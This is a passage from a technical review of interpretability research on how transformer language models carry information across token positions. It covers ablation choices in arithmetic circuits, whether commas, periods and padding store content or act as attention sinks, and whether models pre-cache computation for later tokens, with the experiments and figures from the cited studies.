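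The choice of ablation matters in other circuits too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. The choice of prompts therefore determines what counts as input-specific. CAMA varies the numbers but keeps the operators fixed. In "42 + 20 − 15", the column over "15" can combine the minus sign with the number, and CAMA counts this step as task-general. If the average had mixed addition with subtraction, CAMA would have removed this step as well. The finding is therefore only that the numbers don't need to be combined with each other before the last position.

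Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports two ablations of the same 12 neurons at the last position of a small Qwen model. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model depended on these neurons, but their activations were nearly the same whichever country the question was about.

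### Whether the full model works this way

A circuit that is sufficient for a task may not be the one that the full model uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Yavuz found similar redundancy in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching a group of 12 neurons often made a model answer a two-step question with the intermediate entity, such as Simba instead of Scar. For 17 of the 28 questions where this worked, patching either of two non-overlapping subsets of the group also worked. Outperforming random components doesn't identify the circuit the model uses either, since all 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) outperformed 100 random sets of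 connections of the same size.

The full Llama-3-8B might normally compute 42 + 20 at an earlier position, and add the separate numbers at the last position only when CAMA has erased the partial sum. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that this kind of substitution happens.

One safeguard is to check completeness, which requires that removing the circuit ruins performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. Mamidanna and colleagues ran a partial version of this check by blocking the last position, one layer at a time, from attending to anything but itself and the start marker in the otherwise unmodified model. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they did this at layer 15, and on all but two tasks at layer 16.

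They also removed heads from the full model. It kept 98.8% accuracy on A + B + C without 59 of the 64 heads, and the remaining five were the same as in the circuit. The logit lens gave similar readings for the full model and the circuit, with the correct answer reliably among the top three tokens from about layer 24.

These checks are good evidence that the full model transfers the numbers in layers 15 and 16. They are weaker evidence that it transfers separate numbers, since a head that attends to "20" could be transferring the partial sum 62, and blocking it would do just as much damage. CAMA itself provides better evidence. The circuit uses the full model's parameters without retraining, so if the last position normally relied on a stored 62, it would now receive a blend of many partial sums and usually get the answer wrong. A faithfulness of 0.995 makes that reliance unlikely unless a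 backup takes over almost perfectly. Patching between two prompts with the same intermediate sum, as described in the first section, would test for stored partial sums more directly.

Blocking layer 13 also harmed the full model on A − B + C and A − B − C. This doesn't fit with the circuit's faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C, because layer 13 is part of the circuit's waiting period. On these problems, the full model apparently depends on something the circuit doesn't need. The researchers don't explain this discrepancy.

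### Other studies of arithmetic

Experiments on the unmodified model support this timing. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B adds two numbers of up to three digits. Copying the vector at the last position from one sum into another had no effect in the lower layers. Above a sharp boundary, it made the model give the answer to the sum the vector came from every time. Switching off all attention above the boundary left accuracy at 99.9% or more. Yan's tables put the boundary just after layer 16, counting from zero, though the text is inconsistent by one layer. This boundary matches the end of the transfer period in All-for-One.

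This doesn't rule out earlier computation. The column over the second number can access both numbers, so it could already compute the sum. Yan replaced all the earlier columns at once, which would change the answer whether they held the sum or only the numbers.

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) also reports that the last position collects the numbers in layers 12 to 17, and none before layer 12. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that attention brings the relevant information to the last token and that the MLPs there produce the result. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes neurons that add digit by digit, but the search covered only layers where the numbers had already reached the last position, so it is not independent evidence that no addition happens earlier.

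*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) looks for intermediate results in problems such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the model has to multiply first. In 63.6% of the 4,401 problems that Llama-3.2-3B solved, the logit lens ranked the intermediate result (here 9) first at some layer between 16 and 27, always after an MLP. The paper does not specify the token position. If it was the last one, the model did both steps there, which is compatible with All-for-One.

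In their ablations, setting the attention output of layer 0 to zero made 95.7% of the answers wrong. This does not necessarily contradict a long waiting period, because zeroing removes the context along with the numbers, much like the alternatives to CAMA that failed.

### The conflict with two-step recall

In two-step recall, Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer at an earlier position and the final answer at the last position. Mamidanna and colleagues acknowledge that their result for three-number sums contradicts this pattern. They suggest that training, which rewards every position for predicting its own next token, leaves little capacity for computing partial results. But the models in the recall experiments had the same kind of training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

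The usefulness of the intermediate result may also matter. Identifying the performer of "Imagine" helps to predict many possible continuations, whereas 62 rarely helps to predict what comes straight after "42 + 20". The methods also differ, since Biran and colleagues looked for what an unmodified model contains and CAMA shows what a model can do without. A model could compute a partial sum at an earlier position and never use it.

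In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers at earlier positions of Llama 3.1 70B and found that skipping those in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions. In an arithmetic example with the 8B model, erasing a token's vector mattered only until about the middle of the network, and this point was no later for tokens used in later steps of the calculation. They conclude that the model doesn't build later steps on the results of earlier ones. The finding is consistent with the last position collecting all the numbers in a single short transfer. But erasing the vectors over the numbers can't reveal steps that the last position takes after collecting them, and the intermediate products in Llama-3.2-3B suggest that such steps exist.

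The pattern also depends on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps did use deeper layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on these problems mostly did not have this effect.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave models short family stories that require combining a chain of relations, for example to infer that a son's sister is a daughter. They changed one relation in a story and copied vectors back from the original story to trace where information about that relation went. In most of the pretrained models, this information moved to other positions in earlier layers when the chain was longer. So the layers that moved information between positions varied with the problem, contrary to what Csordás and colleagues had found.

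In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on these stories, patching showed that information about early relations passed through the columns over later family words before it reached the end. Curth and colleagues think that these models learn to combine relations speculatively, before the text reveals which two people the question is about. But their patches don't show whether the columns hold a combined relation, such as "grandson", or only forward the original ones. All-for-One rules out even forwarding, because each number there goes straight to the last position.

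## Testing whether punctuation and padding store information

Unlike the numbers in the All-for-One circuit, some information seems to stop at tokens with no content of their own before reaching the last position. A comma doesn't express an opinion of a film, so if the column over a comma represents a reviewer's opinion, attention must have brought that opinion from earlier words. This makes punctuation and padding good places to look for stored information. However, a model may depend on such a token without storing anything about the text there.

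### Sentiment at the commas

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models represent whether a text is positive or negative. It found that one direction in the residual stream captures most of this information. Five ways of estimating the direction from adjectives in simple film reviews gave similar results.

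In GPT-2 small, two heads gather the sentiment of a short review at the word "movie" in its closing phrase, "This movie is". Other heads then read the sentiment from "movie" as well as from the original adjective and verb. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization.

The main test used Pythia-2.8B and stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the model should assign a higher probability to "nervous" than to "excited". The attention heads that carried John's preference forward attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words in that phrase.

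To check that the comma supplied information, the researchers copied value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences. They froze all the attention weights so that the model could not respond by attending to other tokens.

| Positions that receive values from the opposite story | Change in the score difference between the two answers |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
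| Only the words before the comma | −38% |
| Only the comma | −37% |

The comma therefore matters about as much as all the words before it. The two partial effects also add up to the full effect, which is consistent with later positions getting the preference by two separate routes.

In another version, a period and then irrelevant text about the person's hat followed each preference. With more irrelevant text, patching the period had a larger effect relative to patching the phrase before it. The ratio of the two effects was 0.29 with no irrelevant text, 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. These are only four measurements on one kind of story, and Tigges and colleagues describe them as a first step.

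They also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36%, nearly half as much. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect.

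The commas' share of the effect is smaller when measured by the score difference between "positive" and "negative". That difference fell by 71% when the researchers removed the direction everywhere and by 18%, about a quarter as much, when they removed it only at commas. Accuracy falls only if the removal makes the wrong answer score higher than the right one, so the two measures can differ.

Replacing each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector lowered performance by 19 points, about the same as removing the sentiment direction alone. So sentiment is probably most of what the commas contribute to this task. But the model may not compute the clause's sentiment at the comma. A copy of "horrible" stored there would also lie along the sentiment direction, because the researchers derived that direction from adjectives. Some of the computation clearly happens at the words themselves.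 In GPT-2 small, the sentiment reading at "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts negative and becomes positive in later layers.

### Reconstructing the text from one position

Sentiment is a single property, and a position could hold much more. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from one position. They combine the vectors from all layers of that position into one vector eᵢ and train a copy of the language model to write out the preceding tokens w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ from it. The score is

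Cᵢ = −log P( w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ )

A low score means the reconstruction assigns a high probability to the real text. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in OPT, Phi and Llama models of various sizes. Nouns were among the hardest to reconstruct from.

More recent models show something similar. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the periods after sentences and lists in seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each of five layers, they trained a decoder to reproduce the preceding words from the period's vector. The decoder was always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even from the first layer's vector. It usually reproduced exactly more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of sentences with more complicated grammar.

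The simple sentences all have the same form, with 80 possible occupations and 16 possible verbs, so the decoder had to recover only three words. But it succeeded at the first layer, where attention has run only once, which is enough to collect the words but hardly enough to work out what they mean together. For the complicated sentences, word order also described the period's vector better than grammatical roles did. At least in these tests, the period's vector looks more like a compressed copy of the sentence than a summary of its meaning.

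McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders, like probes, may extract information that the language model never uses. They tested whether one model, GPT-OSS-20b, uses the structure they found, but they replaced the vectors at all input tokens together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors at the periods.

### Deleting tokens, or only hiding them

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether punctuation and common function words such as "the", "and" and "in" matter by deleting them from the prompt. They ran four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 on BABILong. Deleting the function words lowered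 it by 3.0 to 6.5 points on MMLU.

Deletion is an imperfect test because it changes the text. "In" and "on" mean different things, and a comma can show where one item ends and the next begins. The researchers tried to address this by asking GPT-4o to delete only what would not alter the meaning, and accuracy on MMLU still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. But they did not delete a similar number of other words for comparison. The larger losses from missing punctuation on BABILong could occur because punctuation stores information over long distances, or just because it helps the model separate the relevant facts from the rest.

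*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) restricted attention without changing the text, to save memory by discarding most of the KV cache. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each position could attend only to the first three tokens, the most recent 256 tokens, and all earlier separators, such as commas, periods and line breaks. With about half the usual cache, the model solved 77.2% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 77.3% under full attention.

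They also compared keeping separators with keeping other tokens, which the deletion study did not do. The model solved about 71% when it kept more recent tokens instead of the separators, with about the same amount of cache, and 70% to 73% when it kept every fourth or fifth token. So separators are more useful to keep than other tokens. The advantage was smaller on MMLU, where the model scored 64.7% with separators and 62% to 63% with the alternatives.

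It is less clear what information the separators supply. The GSM8K prompts began with eight worked examples, and the problems are short, so the most recent 256 tokens may often have included the whole problem. If so, the separators mainly carried information from the examples, such as how to set out a solution. Another test more directly examines whether separators store information specific to the input. The researchers hid a fact in a long text, and the model could usually retrieve it after the fact's own words had left the cache, while a model that kept only the first and most recent tokens could not. This is good evidence of storage in ordinary models only if the tested model had not learned to work this way. Chen and colleagues trained some of their models under the restriction, which forces information into the separators.

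### Attention sinks

Chen and colleagues took up the idea because separators receive so much attention. But punctuation, like the start marker, can also be an attention sink, which receives weight when a head has nothing to retrieve. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two current interpretations of a sink, either as a null position or as a place where the model stores information to retrieve later.

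High attention to a punctuation mark does not show whether the mark stores information. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation marks in a translation model receive attention in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, a frequency that does not depend on the sentence before the mark.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 numbers per layer. Up to four of them are these massive activations, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. They occur only at the first token and at the first period or line break. From the next layer on, most of the attention goes to those two positions.

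Setting the four massive activations to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8% and left it unable to predict ordinary text. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.9%. The model works only when these activations are large, but they hardly depend on what the text is about, so the damage from zeroing them doesn't show that the first period stores vital information about the text.

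The sink role can also move from one token to another. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first period, but that they disappear from the period when a start marker comes before the text. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), researchers trained models with a fixed, meaningless token at a chosen position in every text. The first token was the sink again only when the meaningless token was more than about 16 positions from the start.

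A sink and a store should therefore respond differently to the usual interventions:

| Intervention on the token | If it is only a sink | If it stores something the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to it | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy falls |
| Set its vector to zero | Accuracy may collapse | Accuracy falls |
| Use its average vector over many texts | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Use its vector from a text with different content | Little change | The answer shifts towards the other text |

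Only the last two rows distinguish between the accounts. The commas in Pythia-2.8B behave like stores in both, because replacing their vectors with averages lowered accuracy by 19 points and substituting values from the opposite story shifted the answer. The first period in LLaMA2-7B behaves like a sink.

A token could both act as an attention sink and store information. Sun and colleagues changed only the massive activations in the period's vector, so the thousands of other numbers in it could still have held a summary. But they also found evidence against this: the two sinks contribute nearly the same thing to every other position, and that contribution is very similar across texts. The only period this result covers is the first. Later periods in LLaMA2-7B have no massive activations and could well store information.

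Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a role between the two for sinks that form later in a text. Every token that attends to such a sink receives the same addition to its vector, which later layers can use as a tag to tell which tokens belong together.

They show how this could work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. In the first layer, all the numbers after the separator attend to it and receive a very large value in one coordinate as a tag. The numbers before the separator cannot attend to it, so they stay untagged. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all tagged numbers and ignores the others, which gives the average.

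The average-vector test would class this separator as a sink because the tag is the same whatever the numbers are, even though the separator's place in the sequence determines the answer. There is still little evidence that large models do this. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens form groups according to the sink they attend to, and the groups are still visible in deeper layers. Compressing the model in ways that removed some sinks also made it worse at learning from examples in the prompt, but compression changes much else, so the missing sinks may not be the cause.

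### Necessary and sufficient punctuation

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient for simple reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three models chose correctly between true, false and unknown at least 93% of the time.

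The researchers then set vectors to zero after one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors at the periods and the question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they kept only those vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

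Zeroing a token, the necessity half of the test, harms the model whether the token is a store or a sink. The sufficiency half can distinguish them because a sink would not contain the answer. But in GPT-2, the five layers where the question mark alone is enough are the last five, and the question mark is the last token of the example prompt. If the model gives its answer at that position, the answer has to be there by the upper layers, whatever the token is.

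In GPT-2, the periods were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient. The researchers also replaced the vector over the first period with one from another prompt, for example one that begins "Ben is purple", and asked "Is Ben purple?" At layer 4, this made DeepSeek answer in line with the other prompt in about 60% of cases, compared with just over 20% at other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. At about the same layer, replacing the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect. This is consistent with information moving from the sentence to its period, and an attention sink alone would not produce it.

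In Gemma, replacing the period's vector had almost no effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma learned from a larger model's outputs, or because the models can process different amounts of text at once. The three models differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

Another of their results shows how unnatural zeroing is. GPT-2 did well with only the question mark left at layer 4, but it did worse as the researchers restored more of the other words while leaving the periods at zero. They think the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the reason, a model that gets worse as it recovers more of its original activations is not working normally, so the exact count of layers deserves little weight.

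### Padding, and spare positions in image models

Padding has even less content than punctuation. When software runs several prompts together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make all the prompts the same length. In language models, it also masks these tokens so that no other position can attend to them, which means that computation at padding positions can't affect the answer. Filler tokens differ mainly in that later positions can attend to them.

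Models that generate images from text often leave the padding unmasked. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model produces the image from them. In *Padding Tone* (2025), Toker and colleagues tested six such models with a form of activation patching. They encoded a prompt with its padding, then replaced the vectors at the word positions with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. If the image still matched the original prompt, the padding must have stored some of the prompt's content.

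The text encoder stored useful information in the padding if the developers had trained it along with the image model, but not if they had kept it fixed, as in Stable Diffusion 2. One model with a trained encoder, LLaMA-UNet, uses a Llama language model as its encoder, and its images from the padding alone matched the prompts better than its images from the words alone. Most of the content was in the padding closest to the words. Images from the first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 on a standard measure of how well an image fits a text, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. When the researchers scaled down the changes that fine-tuning had made to the Llama model, it used fewer padding tokens, so fine-tuning had taught it to use positions that a language model normally ignores.

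FLUX has a fixed encoder, but its diffusion model keeps updating the text vectors while it produces the image. When the diffusion model could use only the padding, its images scored 0.22 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for a blank one. Images made from the words alone also scored 0.33, so the padding wasn't needed to match the prompt. The padding seemed to hold visual details instead, such as the cosy look of a living room. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that chat-template tokens play a similar role in large image generators.

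Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, also have spare positions. Patches of empty background often become sinks, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). In 2023, Darcet and colleagues added blank tokens called registers to these models, intending them to collect information about the whole image. The models' attention became smoother and their performance improved.

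Sun and colleagues tested this idea by replacing every register vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removes anything specific to the image. The largest model's classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and that of the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This suggests the registers work as sinks for classification, but they could still hold information about the image that other tasks need, such as locating an object.

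## Telling preparation for later tokens from by-products

In the stories about John and Mark, the column over a comma held John's preference, and later positions read it there. The column's own output, however, only predicts the token after the comma. The preference may help with that prediction, in which case its usefulness to later positions is a by-product. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such by-products breadcrumbs. But the model could also compute something at the comma that doesn't help predict the next token, only because it will be useful at later positions. Wu et al. call this pre-caching.

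Ablation and patching can't distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching, because later positions depend on the column's contents in both cases. The two differ in why training produced those contents, so the most direct tests change the training.

### Splitting the training gradient

Training lowers a loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the total loss. All positions share the same parameters θ, but Wu and colleagues treat each position i as having its own copy θᵢ, and set the copies equal at the end. Under the causal mask, the loss ℓⱼ at position j depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ. The chain rule then gives

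gradient = the sum over all i of ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + the sum over all i < j of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The gradient terms ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ train a column to predict its own next token. The terms ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j > i, reach the column through attention and train it to help a later column. Only these later-position terms encourage pre-caching. With three positions, they are ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂. They soon outnumber the same-position terms as the text gets longer, but Wu and colleagues found that the same-position part of the gradient was consistently larger over the training of Pythia-410M.

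Myopic training deletes the later-position terms. The model still attends to earlier positions, but no column gets credit for being useful to a later one. If this works, training ends at parameters θ̃ such that

θ̃ = the θ that minimises the sum over all i of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Here θ̃ stands for the copies at the earlier positions and θ for the copy at position i. The model predicts each next token as well as it can, given the contents of the earlier columns. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that such a model can reach minus the lowest loss of an unrestricted model. If this gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a θ̃, but only under conditions (such as a convex loss) that neural networks don't meet, so the measured gaps are estimates.

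### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that rewards it. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a flag that is on with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the flag is on

yₙ = xₙ, if the flag is off

The value sin(10xₙ) is never useful at position n. A two-layer transformer can do the task easily if its first layer computes this value at every position and its second layer adds up the last ten values. Without that preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

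Models with ordinary training reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Preparation reduced the loss even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰) are never used in an answer. The loss there was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training.

Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer of the ordinary models. A linear probe couldn't have computed this value from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

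The task rules out breadcrumbs, so it can't show how common pre-caching is in other tasks. Multiplication is a less contrived task. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 to multiply numbers written digit by digit. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Padding the numbers with zeros helped only the ordinary model, which is relevant to the filler tokens discussed in the next section.

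### GPT-2 and larger models

For natural language, they trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million texts of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary model's earlier columns | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

GPT-2's loss is 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 without access to earlier positions, so the myopia gap is 0.12. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27, 30, and 206 equally likely tokens, respectively. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%. On this evidence, most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier positions doesn't depend on training the computation there to help later tokens.

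The gap compares two training runs, so it measures how well a model can do without pre-caching, not how much pre-caching a given model does. A model could devote much of its capacity to later tokens and still end up with almost the same loss as one that devoted none. The model in the third row of the table leaves all preparation to the frozen ordinary model and can devote its whole capacity to the next token, yet it improves the loss by only 0.02. Whatever preparation the ordinary GPT-2 does therefore reduces its accuracy on the current token only slightly.

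The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the first few positions, where there are few earlier tokens to draw on, and then fell behind. Results from 64-token texts may therefore understate the value of pre-caching in long documents.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, because they started from pretrained models and trained them further on 10 million short texts, with or without the later-position terms. Their original training had already rewarded pre-caching, so the gap partly measures how quickly myopic training undoes it. The training settings also differed between models, with the largest taking eight times as many update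 steps as the smallest, at a lower learning rate.

### Where a single feature comes from

A myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace the origin of single features, meaning directions in the residual stream at one layer and position. They compute the gradient of each position's loss twice, once normally and once with the gradient blocked at the vector in question. With Lᵢ as the loss for the token right after position i, this gives three components:

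direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(blocked)

pre-cached = the sum over all j > i of ( ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ(blocked) )

shared = the sum over all j of ∇Lⱼ(blocked)

The three components add up to the full gradient. The shared component exists because the model uses the same parameters at every position. If a feature is useful at question marks, training may build it there, and it may then also appear at commas, where it has no use. At commas, the feature is a by-product of training at question marks, not of predicting the token after the comma. Myopic training doesn't remove the shared component, so even a myopic model can contain features that are useless where they occur.

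To attribute a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, find the feature's direction with a probe, and repeat the training run exactly. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each component moves the feature towards its final form.

Rofin and colleagues applied this to a small transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. The model receives only the list of moves and has to predict a legal next one. Earlier researchers had found that probes can read the whole board from such a model, which is puzzling because many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's influence, with positive numbers meaning the component helped to build the feature.

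| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct component is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model still learns them, mostly through shared parameters and less through pre-caching. It learns them less well than useful squares, and the difference grows in deeper layers. The results come from a single training run and 16 central squares, and they varied a lot between positions, so the relative sizes of the components are rough estimates.

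Pre-caching matters more when a task needs two rounds of attention. In one of the paper's toy tasks, the model reads ten random tokens and then must output whichever token most often followed "A". As with an induction head, each column must record which token came before it, and that record doesn't help predict the next random token. Myopic models got 76% right, while models with ordinary training got at least 99%.

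### Two very different myopia gaps

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, and Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. Grammar apparently doesn't require it, since probes for parts of speech worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones, and those features came from the direct component. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token is, which depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

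Model size is unlikely to explain the difference between the gaps. The TinyStories models had four layers, compared with GPT-2's twelve, and in the Pythia experiments smaller models had smaller gaps.

A more likely explanation is that "myopic" means something different in each study. When a head at position j reads position i, it multiplies the vector at i by the key and value matrices. Wu and colleagues count this multiplication as part of the work at j. They block the gradient at the vector itself, so the loss at j can still train the two matrices. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values are computed, except for each position's own key and value, so the loss at j trains the matrices only through j's attention to itself.

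For example, an attention head at "=" should fetch 42 from an earlier column. In the first set-up, training on an error at "=" can adjust the key matrix to make numbers easy to find and the value matrix to pass on the quantity. In the second, it can adjust only the query at "=" and how the result is used there. This much stricter restriction removes the incentive to prepare information, but it also makes it harder to learn to read information that is already there. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from breadcrumbs that the model didn't learn to read.

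Training length could matter too. The TinyStories models took 1,000 update steps and the GPT-2 models about 9,000, so the myopic TinyStories models may have had less time to learn other strategies. The texts also differ, and predicting children's stories that keep returning to the same few characters may depend more on two-step attention circuits. Training one model on one dataset with each version of the block would show how much the choice of version matters. Until then, 0.12 is the better estimate of what preparation itself contributes, at least for a model of GPT-2's size.

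### How far ahead a feature acts

Repeating the training run is too expensive for a large model. For finished models, Rofin and colleagues propose a ratio, Q(w), that needs only an ablation. They remove feature w at one position and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Let d₁ be the change in the prediction of the next token, d₂ the change for the token after that, and so on, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Then

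Q(w) = ( d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + … ) / d₁

Suppose removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.50 and the following three by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Then Q is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and most of the feature's effect is on the next prediction. If the next prediction changes by 0.01 and the following three by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, Q is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, and nearly all of the effect comes later. If the first change were 0.001 and the later ones stayed the same, Q would be 300, so a very large Q mainly indicates that the next prediction hardly depends on the feature.

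They measured Q for 14,565 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, over about ten tokens after each ablation. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each rarely active. Q was typically between about 0.1 and 1, but it was 0.011 for a feature for the article "An" and 13,711 for one for class and method definitions in program code. A feature for colons and other punctuation had a Q of 757, which fits the evidence that later positions read from punctuation. Features related to code or formal structure were overrepresented at both extremes.

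Q shows what a feature does in the finished model but not how it came about, because the formula leaves out the shared component and the link between Q and the gradient holds only close to the final parameters. A feature with a high Q could have started as a by-product that later layers learned to use.

### Predicting tokens several steps ahead

Much of the interest in pre-caching began with a 2023 finding by Pal and colleagues that a single hidden vector contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Rofin and colleagues tested whether this information is there because the model is preparing those tokens. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from one vector in Gemma 2, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching were responsible, the maps should have relied on features with a high Q. But reliance on a feature correlated negatively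 with its Q at every distance, so the maps relied more on direct features.

This makes sense if the same information helps to predict many tokens. In a recipe, a feature for cooking makes "butter" more likely both as the next word and as the fifth word from now. A column that represents the topic to predict its own next token therefore also contains information about later words. But pre-cached information doesn't have to make any particular word more likely. When a previous-token head records at "sat" that "cat" came before it, the record is useful only if "cat" appears again, and it doesn't help to predict the next five words.

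Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that future tokens can be highly predictable even when the model doesn't need to plan, as when it always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, the probes predicted tokens eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

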